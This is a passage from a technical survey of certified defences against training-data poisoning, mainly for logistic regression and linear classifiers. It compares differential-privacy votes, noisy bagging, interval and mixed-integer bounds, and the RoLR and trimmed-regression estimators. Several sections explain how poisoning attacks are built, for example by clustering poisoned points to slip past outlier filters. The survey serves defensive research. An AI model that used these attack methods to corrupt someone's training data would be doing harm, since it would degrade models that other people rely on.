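| 1 | 73.1% | 2.16 | 0.98% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.10 | 0.98% | 0.89% |

The sampling term is also large. At ε = 1 and b = 1%, bringing it below 0.1 takes about 22 million comparisons (own calculation). Larger coefficients increase both terms, because 1/γ rises from 5 at B = 1 to 150 at B = 5.

Zhou and colleagues have a second bound for features that barely vary in some directions, which gives those directions less weight. Its corruption term is of order √α/γ, again multiplied by c(ε) when the corruption comes after the randomisation. They suspect that a better analysis could reduce this factor to √c(ε). They also report that corruption did more harm after randomisation than before it in experiments with GPT2-large, a neural language model that their theorems do not cover.

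Group privacy protects only against corruption before the randomisation, because an attacker who acts later changes the output of the privacy mechanism directly (own observation). When a trusted organisation collects the raw data and adds noise during training, any data poisoning happens before the noise is added. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error on the predicted probabilities, and its bounds fit this observation. The errors from privacy and corruption are simply added together when the noise comes during training, but corruption after local randomisation again does more damage.

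## Certificates computed for a given dataset

A defender can compute a certificate, such as the ridge limit 2α/Λ, from the training data without assuming how those data were generated. Other methods train many randomised models and count their votes, or bound the effect any attack could have on a single training run. Voting methods have certified predictions with up to a few per cent of the training data poisoned, mostly on image datasets. Exact methods have so far handled only linear models with at most a few hundred training points.

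### Votes of private models

Suppose a defender trains 1,000 private models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and 930 of them approve a loan applicant. A standard confidence interval then puts the true probability of approval above 90%, with 99.9% confidence. If each model has pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, group privacy limits the probability of rejection after k replaced records to

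0.1 · e^(0.1k)

This stays below 50% up to k = 16, so no attack on 16 or fewer records can reverse the majority (own calculation). The certificate covers the majority vote. The vote combines 1,000 private outputs, so it does not itself have ε = 0.1.

Certifying against more poisoned records requires nearly unanimous votes and many more models. If all 1,000 models agree, the certificate covers 42 records. Covering 100 records would take about 300,000 models that all agree (own calculation).

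For output perturbation, drawing many models takes little compute because only the noise changes. But the vote is unnecessary (own deduction). The noise is symmetric, so the majority vote always matches the noiseless fit's prediction, and the ridge limit certifies that fit at least as well. With 10,000 points, 20 features, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, an input of length 1 that gets 90% of the votes has a noiseless score of about 1.16. Group privacy certifies its prediction against 16 replaced points, and the ridge limit certifies it against 57.

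Private votes are more useful where no such limit exists, as with neural networks or logistic regression trained by DP-SGD without a penalty.

### Counting changed points in DP-SGD

For DP-SGD with gradients clipped to length 1, let q be the probability that a record enters the batch at a given step, and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) extended Ma and colleagues' average guarantee to individual predictions by analysing how r changed records affect a single step.

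*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies an error in the 2023 analysis. That analysis correctly uses 1 − (1 − q)^r as the probability that a batch contains at least one changed record, but it assumes that the changed records together shift the sum of gradients by at most 1. A batch can contain all r changed records, which can shift the sum by up to r. The correction keeps the probability and replaces the noise level σ with σ/r.

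The error is most obvious when every batch contains the whole dataset (q = 1), a common way to train logistic regression. The uncorrected formula then gives the same protection against 1,000 changed records as against one (own observation).

The correction is valid but pessimistic, because it treats every batch with a changed record as if it contained all r changed records. The 2026 paper therefore also develops a more exact method, which tracks the whole distribution of the number of changed records in a batch, a binomial, through training.

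It does so with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of a single pair (ε, δ). Let p₁ be a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's share. The prediction is certified if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the winner's lowest share under attack, and the second is 1 minus the runner-up's highest share under attack. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when the winner's lowest share is greater than the runner-up's highest share. The two maxima may occur at different values of ε, including negative ones.

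To cover a total of R additions and removals, the method computes a profile for each of the R + 1 possible splits between them and requires the condition to hold for all of them. It combines the profiles of the individual training steps numerically. The certificate is tight, meaning no method that uses only the vote shares and the noise settings could certify more.

The experiments used ResNet18, a neural network pretrained on ImageNet photos and then fine-tuned on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The certificates therefore cover poisoning of the fine-tuning data but not of ImageNet (own observation). The new accounting certified higher accuracy under poisoning than the earlier type.

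The budgets can be estimated from the published settings (own calculation). For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the settings were batches of 128, σ = 3 and 8 passes through the data. With this much noise, training is almost equivalent to releasing one Gaussian variable whose mean shifts by 0.048 standard deviations per changed record. A prediction with a true vote share of p is then certified as long as R is below Φ⁻¹(p)/0.048, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution.

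| True vote share of the winner | Additions and removals certified |
|---|---|
| 75% | 14 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 99% | 48 |
| 99.9% | 64 |

At a 99% vote share, the corrected version of the 2023 formula would certify four or five changes. The uncorrected formula would give 52, which is close to the true 48 because batches with two or more changed records are still rare at this sampling rate. Applying ordinary group privacy to the same training run with δ = 0.00001 gives 25.

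These numbers depend on the noise, the batch size and the length of training, but not on the model, so they also hold for logistic regression trained in the same way. Replacing a record counts as two changes, so the budget is 24 replacements. Training for 15 passes instead of 8 reduces the budget from 48 changes to 35. With all other settings fixed, the budget grows only with the square root of the dataset size. For five million images it would be 487 changes, or 0.01% of the data, compared with 0.1% for 50,000 images (own calculation).

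The same accounting covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also changes the test input, for example by adding a small pattern. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the test input and combines the privacy profile of this noise with that of training. If the attacker can move the input by two standard deviations of the noise, the budget of 48 falls to 24 (own calculation).

Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021) is a simpler alternative that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing a point affects only one part, so with 100 parts the certificate can cover at most 49 such changes. The method needs no noise or repeated training, but each model is trained on only 1% of the data.

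### Votes with noisy data

Defenders can also randomise the data instead of the training algorithm. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) draw a small random sample of the training set, called a bag. They add noise to its features, and possibly its labels, and train a model on it. They repeat this thousands of times and take a vote over the models' predictions.

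The attacker replaces points but does not add or remove any. Four separate budgets describe the attack: how many training points change, how far each one's features move, whether its label changes, and how far the test input moves. The certificate needs a limit on how much such an attack can change the distribution of noisy bags. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions. One example is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. The hockey-stick divergences, a family of f-divergences, contain the same information as the privacy profile.

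The limit comes from grouping bags by how many poisoned points they contain. With k draws and a poisoned share α, the number s of poisoned draws follows a binomial distribution. If each poisoned point can move by at most a distance d and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the total variation distance is at most

Σ P(s) · (2Φ(d√s/(2σ)) − 1)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. In a two-class problem, the vote is safe if the winner's share exceeds 50% plus this limit. The table applies this to bags of 50 draws with 1% poisoning and σ = 0.5 (own calculation).

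| How far each poisoned point can move | Largest change in a vote share | Share the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 88.1% |
| Any distance | 39.5% | 89.5% |

The noise makes little difference once points can move by 2. Rose and Oprea found the same on the handwritten digits of MNIST with this noise level, where the certified budget was much larger than that of plain bagging at a distance of 1 but almost the same at 2. A distance of 1 is very small, since turning a single black pixel white moves an image that far.

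Unlike DP-SGD in the example above, plain bagging also protects against a fixed share of poisoned data, however large the dataset. But even with unanimous votes, more than half the bags must be free of poison. This limits bags to 68 points at 1% poisoning, 13 at 5% and 6 at 10% (own calculation), and a logistic regression with many features learns little from 13 points.

The largest certified budgets in these experiments come from the easy task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. When the attacker could change features by a distance of up to 1 and also flip labels, some predictions remained certified with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. Against a backdoor attack with the same distance limit and unchanged labels, over 45% of test images were classified correctly and certified at 2% poisoning. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without bagging certified nothing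 beyond 0.5% poisoning. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes.

The certificate treats the learner as a black box, so it would apply to logistic regression too. The experiments used 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Training this many models is sometimes unnecessary for a linear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) found an efficient way to certify a classifier fitted by linear regression against label flips.

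### A bound on the loss after outlier removal

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) gave an early deterministic certificate for learners that first remove outliers and then minimise the average loss. It bounds the average loss on the clean data but does not certify individual predictions.

The argument is short in the case without a penalty (own derivation). Suppose the filter passes only points in some set F, and there are ρ poisoned points for every clean one. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss of the learned model is at most its total loss, divided by the number of clean points. The learned model minimises that total, so no other θ has a lower one. And at any fixed θ, each poisoned point contributes at most the largest loss in F. Therefore

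clean loss of the learned model ≤ min over θ of [clean loss(θ) + ρ · max over F of loss(θ; x, y)]

For logistic regression without an intercept, a filter that removes points with norm above 1 limits the loss of any remaining point to log(1 + e^‖θ‖). The right-hand side is then a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. If some θ of norm 5 has a clean loss of 0.2, the bound is at most 0.25 at ρ = 1%, 0.45 at 5% and 0.70 at 10%. The last value is slightly above log 2, the loss of a model that always predicts a probability of 50%. Since every misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, the bound at ρ = 1% allows an error rate of up to 36% on the clean data (own calculation).

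The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot shift the filter's limits, that the filter keeps the clean points, or at least those that matter for the fit, and that the clean training loss is close to the loss on new data. The defender also needs a clean dataset to compute the bound, so the certificate is better suited to testing a planned defence than to certifying data that may already be poisoned.

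### Intervals carried through training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the model's coefficients during gradient descent. After every step, the method computes a region that contains every coefficient vector the attacker could have produced so far. In the simplest version, this region is given by one interval per coefficient. The method certifies a prediction if every vector in the final region gives that prediction. The attacker may remove training points, replace them or change them within limits, and the model may be linear or a neural network.

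The guarantee holds for one particular training run. The starting coefficients, the order of the data and settings such as the step size must be the same with and without the attack.

The difficulty is that intervals can grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. Consider logistic regression with one feature between −1 and 1, 100 training points, one replaced point and a step size of 1 (own example). The replaced point can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02. If the coefficient may already lie up to w away from its clean value, the clean gradient itself is uncertain by up to w/4. Interval arithmetic combines the worst coefficient with the worst gradient, even if the two cannot occur together, so the next deviation can be up to

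1.25w + 0.02

The interval extends 0.67 to either side after 10 steps and 6.9 after 20. In reality, when a coefficient is too large, the gradient pulls it back. If the curvature of the clean loss is at least 0.1 throughout, the true deviation stays within 0.2 however long training lasts.

More precise regions reduce this problem but require more computation. Sosnin and colleagues also describe polytopes, which capture relations between coefficients, and mixed-integer constraints, which are tighter still but involve solving much harder optimisation problems.

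### Exact worst cases for small problems

Treating all of training as one optimisation problem avoids the growth of the intervals. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the final test as constraints. Yes-or-no variables record which points the attacker changes, and a solver searches for the most damaging changes.

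Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. The solver also computes a limit that no attack can exceed. If the worst attack found reaches this limit, the worst case is known exactly. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

The experiments covered linear models but not logistic regression. The classifiers used the hinge loss, whose gradient has only two forms depending on which side of a threshold a point falls, and a yes-or-no variable can represent that. The logistic gradient varies smoothly with the score and has no exact representation of this kind (own explanation). Each problem had at most one hour on eight processor threads:

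| Dataset | Training points and features | Attack solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (two flower species) | 80 points, 4 features | 8 points replaced arbitrarily |
| Diabetes (numerical outcome) | 320 points, 10 features | 50 outcomes changed by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons (artificial data) | 100 points, 9 features after expansion | 5 labels flipped |

On Halfmoons, the solver could not prove the worst case for six or more flips within an hour. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 of 100 labels and 1.2 billion ways to choose 6 (own calculation). A specialised search that retrains the model on every possible set of flips is feasible only up to about four flips.

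Earlier methods that carry looser bounds through training, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified 0% accuracy in all these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. In a set of 80 points, each is more than 1% of the data and has a large effect on every gradient step.

### Why exact answers are hard

Exact certification is difficult even when the attacker can only flip labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants one test point to receive a particular label and knows only that the model is linear. They define robustness as the fewest label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the attacker's label. This number equals the fewest errors a linear classifier can make on the original training labels while giving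 the test point that label.

They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold κ is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The proof translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into data poisoning. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether fewer than κ nodes of a network can touch every link. Each node becomes a negative training point with a 1 in its own coordinate. Each link becomes a positive point with a 1 in the coordinates of both its nodes and in one extra coordinate. The test point has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants it to be classified as negative. Without an intercept, this requires a negative weight on the extra coordinate, so a link point can stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, which requires the attacker to flip that node's label. The smallest successful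 attack therefore flips as many labels as the smallest vertex cover has nodes.

The printed proof omits the intercept, which the paper's classifiers include (own observation). With a weight of 9 on every coordinate and an intercept of −10, all node points and the test point score −1, while link points score 17. The attacker then needs no flips, whatever the network. Adding κ positive training points at the origin repairs the proof, because fewer than κ flips leave at least one of them positive, which prevents a negative intercept.

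Exact answers are impractical to compute for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute a range. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly as a mixed-integer program and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because any linear classifier makes at least the minimum number of errors in each part. However, with p features, a linear classifier can usually fit any p training points and the test point perfectly, so a part with p or fewer points adds nothing to the bound (own deduction). For 784 features, each part therefore needs well over 784 points.

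Any linear classifier that gives the test point the attacker's label provides an upper bound, equal to its number of training errors. Gupta and colleagues use a modified training procedure to find one with few errors. They tested 15 public datasets, and on some of them the average robustness was as low as 3%. In a set of handwritten digits with thousands of training points, flipping two labels was enough to make the classifier label a particular 0 as a 4.

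The lower bound is not a certificate for logistic regression, because a fitted logistic regression does not have to match every training label. Suppose 45 of the 50 points at x = 1 are positive and 45 of the 50 points at x = −1 are negative. Under this definition, making the test point x = 1.1 negative takes 50 flips, but flipping 22 of the positive labels at x = 1 is enough to change the prediction of an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept (own example).

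### The certificates side by side

The budgets in the table come from different datasets and cover different attacks, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Threat model | Largest budget certified | Model | Running cost | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with privacy profiles | Points added or removed, optionally a changed test input | About 48 of 50,000 at a 99% vote share (own calculation) | Neural network, but valid for any model | Many full training runs | Probabilistic |
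| Bagging with noise (Rose and Oprea) | Points replaced within a distance limit, optionally changed labels or test input | 3.5% when telling 1 from 7 | Image classifiers, but valid for any model | 1,000 to 10,000 models on small samples | Probabilistic |
| Loss bound after outlier removal (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Any added points that pass the filter | Just under ρ = 10% in the example above (own calculation) | Logistic regression in the example | One convex problem | Deterministic, under its assumptions |
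| Abstract Gradient Training | Points changed, removed or replaced | None on the three small datasets above | Linear models and neural networks | Bounds computed at every training step | Deterministic, for one training run |
| Exact mixed-integer program (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues) | Points replaced or labels changed | 8 of 80 replaced, 5 of 100 labels flipped | Linear, with hinge or squared loss | Up to an hour on eight threads | Deterministic, for one training run |
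| Partition bound (Gupta and colleagues) | Labels flipped to change one prediction | A range for each test point, sometimes only two flips | Linear classifiers that fit every label, not logistic regression | One mixed-integer program per part | Deterministic |

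## Attacks on ordinary and robust logistic regression

An attack experiment gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Surviving one attack does not show that a model is safe, because a better attack may do more damage. An attacker who adds 5% more training points can make an undefended spam filter based on logistic regression nearly useless. RoLR and trimmed regression did much better in their published tests, but the attackers in those tests did not adapt to the defence.

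### Damage to ordinary regression

The attacker in the study by Costa and colleagues, who adds q points with preset labels, faces a problem with two levels:

maximise, over the poisoned features, the loss of θ̂ on the clean data

where θ̂ minimises the summed loss on all n + q points plus λ‖θ‖²

If we replace the second line with the condition that the learner's gradient is zero, the two levels become a single problem, and a local solver can then search for strong attacks.

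The experiments used eight public datasets, with 30% of each for training and the rest for testing. All features lay between 0 and 1, λ was 1, and the labels of the added points alternated between the two classes. The number of points the attacker added was 5% to 20% of the number of clean points, so the poisoned share α ranged from 4.8% to 16.7%. The accuracy figures below are averages over five random splits. The last column shows, for one of those splits, how far the solver's upper limit on the clean loss lies above the loss under the best attack found. The numbers of training points were calculated for this report from the stated split.

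| Dataset | Clean training points | Accuracy lost at ρ = 5% (percentage points) | At ρ = 10% | At ρ = 20% | Gap to the upper limit at ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 205 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 62% |
| Smarket (stock market direction) | 375 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4% |
| fgl (types of glass) | 64 | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 | 9% |
| College (universities) | 234 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 23% |
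| OJ (juice brands) | 321 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 20% |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 412 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 28.7 | 18% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 106 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 18% |
| Spambase (spam) | 1,380 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 6% |

On Spambase, adding 69 messages lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. With 138 or more, the predictions had almost no correlation with the true labels, and the same happened on College at ρ = 15%. The Smarket model lost little accuracy because it was only 51.2% accurate on clean data.

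Accuracy can also fail to reflect the damage from an attack. On Spambase, accuracy barely changed between ρ = 5% and 20%, while the summed clean loss rose from about 908 to 998. The attacker maximises this loss, which can grow without changing any predicted label.

These attacks are quick to compute. Five runs of the local solver took less than a second on average for every dataset except Spambase, where they took between 8 and 68 seconds.

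The penalty in these experiments is too weak for the ridge certificate to help. On Banknote, the certificate bounds the change in a score by 2.5 per added point, or 52 for 21 points, but no score can exceed about 28 (own calculation).

### The gap between the best attack and the upper limit

A local solver may miss the strongest attack, so Costa and colleagues also ran a global solver, which searches for attacks and computes an upper bound on how strong any attack can be.

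The gradient equation is hard for such a solver because it contains the logistic function. Their reformulation gives every point a new variable a, which stands for σ(u), where u is the point's score with the sign reversed for positive points. For every u and every a between 0 and 1,

log(1 + e^u) + a·log a + (1 − a)·log(1 − a) − a·u ≥ 0

and the left side is zero only if a = σ(u). Requiring the sum of these expressions over all points to be at most zero therefore forces every a to take its correct value. With the gradient equation, this requirement becomes a single convex inequality. The only difficult parts left are products of two unknowns, such as a coefficient and a poisoned feature.

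The solver replaces each product with a range of possible values and narrows the ranges by splitting the problem into cases. For the poisoned points, the range of *a* remained almost the full interval from 0 to 1, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

None of the 128 runs proved that an attack was optimal within its one-hour limit. With the reformulation, the upper limits were between 4.2% and 78.3% above the best attack. Without it, the solver never improved on a limit that needs no solver at all. The learner could always choose θ = 0, which costs log 2 per point, so the total loss of θ̂ on all points is at most (n + q)·log 2. The clean loss is part of that total, so its average is at most

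(1 + ρ) · log 2

This simple version holds for added points with any features and any labels (own observation).

On Banknote at ρ = 5%, the best attack gives an average clean loss of 0.51, the solver's limit is 0.60 and the simple limit is 0.73. A defender can rely only on the limits, and a limit on the loss only weakly constrains accuracy. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss of 0.60 allows an error rate of 87% on the clean training data. Even if the solver had proved that 0.51 was the worst case, that limit would still allow an error rate of 73% (own calculation). The attack itself raised the test error by only 13 percentage points. Closing the gap between the attack and the solver's limit would therefore not give a useful certificate for accuracy. Such a certificate would need a solver that limits the number of errors directly.

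The solver's limits cover only attackers with these preset labels, and an attacker who can choose the labels may do more damage. Costa and colleagues also kept every a slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the limits apply to a slightly restricted problem and are not strict proofs.

### The simulations of RoLR

Feng and colleagues tested RoLR on artificial data with 1,000 clean points and 20 standard normal features. They added up to 1,200 outliers, varying the ratio ρ of outliers to clean points from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. Each outlier had random feature values between −10 and 10 and a label that contradicted the true vector β*. They reported that this kind of outlier was the most harmful in their experiments.

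Ordinary regression reached an error ‖β̂ − β*‖ of about 1.3 at ρ = 0.3, worse than the error of 1 for a vector of zeros. Ordinary regression after RoLR's length filter had a lower error at smaller ρ, but its error exceeded 1 at ρ = 0.5. RoLR still had an error of about 0.5 at ρ = 0.8, where 44% of the data are outliers.

In a second test, the labels were the signs of noisy scores. Ordinary logistic regression began to break down at ρ = 0.2 and eventually misclassified up to 80% of the test points. RoLR's error rate was about 40% as ρ approached 1, which is close to random guessing, and RoLR also broke down beyond ρ = 1.

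The published settings do not fit together (own check). For clean features with unit variance, the filter's threshold is

4 · √(log 20 + log 1000) ≈ 12.6

A typical outlier has length 26, and fewer than three in a million are shorter than 12.6. The filter should therefore have removed every outlier, and ordinary regression on the remaining points should have done as well as on clean data. But its published error rises above 1. Feng and colleagues also told a reviewer that the filter had removed no samples.

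If the filter removed nothing, the printed version of RoLR would have returned the zero vector, as in the earlier counterexample. For β = β*, the outliers' values of y⟨β, x⟩ average −4.6, so at ρ = 0.1 they subtract 0.46 per clean point from the total, more than the roughly 0.4 that the clean points add (own calculation).

The experiments may have used a threshold that removed some of the outliers, or a different kind of trimming. If RoLR trimmed by absolute value, as one reviewer understood, the total at β* would stay positive even at ρ = 0.8 (own calculation). However, the optimization problem would then no longer be convex, so a solver might not find the best direction.

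The errors on clean data are also much smaller than standard theory predicts. Feng and colleagues report 0.06 for ordinary regression and 0.13 for RoLR, but the predicted errors for 1,000 points with 20 features are about 0.32 and 0.34 (own calculation). The simulations may show that some procedure similar to RoLR works on these data, but they are not evidence for the algorithm as printed.

Even if the settings were consistent, large random outliers would be an easy test. Clean points have a length of about 4.5, so almost any cut-off between 8 and 15 separates them from the outliers. Only an outlier's component along β* pulls the fit in the wrong direction, and it averages 4.6 out of a length of 26. An attacker can get the same pull by placing a point of length 4.6 directly along −β*, and that length is normal for a clean point. The counterexample to RoLR's error bound uses this kind of point.

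One reviewer asked what would happen with smaller outliers, which are harder to recognise. Feng and colleagues answered that smaller outliers also do less harm, so the result could be better or worse. This is true if the outliers only shrink, but an attacker can also choose their direction.

### Flipped labels and trimmed regression

A more recent test concerns trimmed logistic regression, which fits a model while ignoring the points with the largest losses. Cederberg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming*, use it as an example for their optimisation software. They give every training point a weight and solve

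minimise Σ wᵢ · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), subject to Σ wᵢ = h and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

The task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 2,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Flipping the labels of 20 training images (1%) reduced the test accuracy of ordinary logistic regression from 99.1% to 89.3%. Trimmed regression, with h, the number of points to keep, set to 95% of the training set, reached 98.4% on the same data and gave all 20 flipped images a weight of zero.

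Part of the damage to ordinary regression probably comes from the lack of a penalty. With 785 coefficients and 2,000 images, the model can fit many of the wrong labels exactly, which distorts its predictions on other images. A ridge penalty alone might have recovered some of the lost accuracy (own inference).

Cederberg and colleagues do not say how they chose the 20 images, and they describe no attack designed to get past the trimming. A clearly written zero labelled as a one is easy to spot, because hundreds of similar images have the other label. An attacker who knows the defence could instead flip the labels of images that resemble each other, so that the wrong labels are consistent. Suppose 30 training images show a one in an unusual style, the attacker relabels 20 of them as zeros, and the learner is allowed to drop 20 points. The learner could drop the 20 flipped images, but it could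 also drop the 10 correctly labelled images, fit the flipped ones, and use its other 10 removals on difficult images elsewhere. The second choice can have the lower loss, and the model then learns that ones in this style are zeros (own example).

Trimming also makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a poor local solution, and an attacker can try to steer it there. This happens in the earlier example, where the trimmed likelihood loop fails because the poisoned points all lie at −1,000θ*. The loop stops at a fit with an average loss of about 0.6 on the points it keeps. A fit near θ* that drops all the poisoned points has an average loss of about 0.5, but the loop never finds it (own calculation).

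*A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (Yang, Lozano and Aravkin, 2017) proves error bounds that hold at every local solution, provided the learner keeps no more points than there are clean ones. Its result for linear regression assumes that the attacker corrupts the outcomes but leaves the features normally distributed, so it does not cover an attack like this one. The paper also works out the theory for graphical models, but not for logistic regression.

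### Attackers who plan for the defence

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested a common defence, removing outliers before training, against attacks designed to evade it. The older attacks they tried all failed to evade the defences, but their new ones succeeded. By adding 3% poisoned points, they raised the test error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Both models were support vector machines, which are linear classifiers similar to logistic regression. Costa and colleagues note that the work also covers attacks on logistic regression.

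Koh and colleagues ran the same poisoned data against five defences, one at a time. Each defence removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. They measured suspicion by:

- the distance from the centre of the class
- the same distance, but only along the line between the two class centres
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- the distance from the low-dimensional space that contains most of the data
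- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

Clustering the poisoned points defeats the last three defences, because points in a tight cluster have close neighbours and pull the model and the low-dimensional space towards themselves. The two defences based on class centres are more stable, because 3% of the points can hardly move a centre. To evade these two, the attacker looks for the most harmful points within the defence's limits.

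Some datasets add constraints, such as the spam data, where each feature is a word count and must be a whole number. Koh and colleagues first solve the problem allowing fractional values, then round randomly. Because rounding spreads out the cluster, they repeat each rounded point two or three times.

Clustering does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that if the defence accepts a convex set of points for each class, two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a larger set of poisoned points can. For logistic regression, a short argument shows why (own derivation). Take all the poisoned points with one label. At the attacker's chosen coefficients, point i has a gradient of size gᵢ times its feature vector xᵢ, where gᵢ = |σ(zᵢ) − yᵢ|. Now replace these points with copies of their average location, weighted by gᵢ. The total gradient stays the same if the number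 of copies is

Σ gᵢ / g

where g is the value of |σ(z) − y| at the new location. Since the function g·log(g/(1 − g)) is convex, this number is never larger than the original number of points. For example, two points with values 0.9 and 0.5 need only 1.74 copies of a single point. The attacker has to round such fractions, so the match is not always exact. A defender who deletes exact duplicates gains little, because the attacker can add a small amount of noise to each copy.

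The certified loss bound after outlier removal does not cover these attacks because it assumes fixed limits, but here the defender computes the limits from the poisoned data.

Koh and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable. A flexible model can fit a few poisoned points and still classify the other points correctly, while a heavily penalised one may have to misclassify clean points to fit the poisoned ones. This is consistent with the ridge certificate, where a stronger penalty also shrinks the scores.

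An attack can work even without knowledge of the defence. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies mainly linear regression, with an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacker balances increasing the model's error against keeping the poisoned points inconspicuous. Each point then does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider adding more points realistic where the data come from sensors, because many devices share the same weaknesses and taking over another one takes little extra effort.

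The attack got past existing defences, including one that repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors, much like the trimmed likelihood loop. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that most of these defences require the poisoned share to be known in advance, and that a wrong estimate can harm the model whether or not it has been attacked. Their defence, BayesClean, does not require this number and rejects points based on the uncertainty of a Bayesian model's predictions. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and the poisoned points were numerous. In some of the experiments, models with an existing defence did worse than models with none. One possible reason is that the poisoned points cause the defence to discard clean data that contradict them (own explanation).

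## Attacks on differentially private learners

When Ma and colleagues attacked private logistic regression, they did much less damage than group privacy allows. The main reason is that their theorem does not account for the ridge penalty, which limits how far any training point can move the fit. Similarly, later experiments suggest that much of DP-SGD's resistance to some attacks comes from clipping the gradients, and that the noise adds little.

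### How the attack works

The attacker knows everything about the training except the noise drawn. In the logistic regression experiments, Ma and colleagues let the attacker change only the features of existing points and required each changed feature vector to have length at most 1. Leaving the labels fixed restricts the attacker little, because without an intercept, moving a point from x to −x has the same effect as flipping its label (own observation).

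The attack repeats three steps:

1. Draw some noise and train the private model with it.
2. Calculate how a small change in each poisoned point's features would change the attack cost.
3. Move the points a little in the direction that lowers the cost.

The second step works because the gradient of the training objective is zero at the fitted coefficients. When the attacker changes a training point, the coefficients must move to keep the gradient at zero. How far they move depends on the inverse of the objective's curvature. A stronger penalty increases the curvature, so the attacker has less effect on the coefficients.

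The attacker also has to choose which k points to change. A quick method picks the points whose features initially have the most influence on the attacker's objective. A slower one first lets every point move, with a penalty on movement, and then keeps the k points that moved furthest. The slower method was generally the most effective, provided the attack took the noise into account instead of targeting the noiseless learner.

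### Three goals on 317 points

The main test used 317 points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, with a diagonal line separating the two classes. The victim was logistic regression with objective perturbation, ε = 0.1 and nΛ = 10. The attacker also had an evaluation set of 317 points in the same disc, labelled by a vertical line, and pursued one of three goals:

- label aversion, which raises the loss on the evaluation set
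- label targeting, which lowers that loss
- parameter targeting, which brings the coefficients close to (2.6, 0), the ordinary fit to the evaluation set

For parameter targeting, the cost is half the squared distance to the target. All figures are averages over the noise.

| Goal | Measure | 10 points changed | All 317 points changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label aversion | Evaluation loss (higher is better for the attacker) | 0.60 | 1.79 |
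| Label targeting | Evaluation loss (lower is better for the attacker) | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameter targeting | Half the squared distance | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Between these extremes, Ma and colleagues varied k from 20 to 100 (6% to 32% of the data) in steps of 20. The attacks became more effective as k grew.

The attacker achieved very little with ten points. Label aversion raises the loss and label targeting lowers it, both from the same clean value, so that value must lie between 0.49 and 0.60, and neither attack can have moved the loss by more than 0.11 (own deduction).

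The noise also hinders the attacker. When Ma and colleagues trained the private learner on the evaluation set itself, the parameter-targeting cost was still 2.12, even though training without noise would give exactly the target parameters. An attacker who can move all the points reduces this cost to 1.20 (the paper also gives 1.08). The fit to the moved points must therefore be less sensitive to the noise (own explanation).

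### Patients and weaker privacy

The second logistic regression test used real records of 310 orthopaedic patients, each with six features, to predict whether a vertebra is abnormal. The attacker picked a cluster of ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae and tried to make the model classify them as normal. The settings were again ε = 0.1 and nΛ = 10, with 20 to 100 poisoned records.

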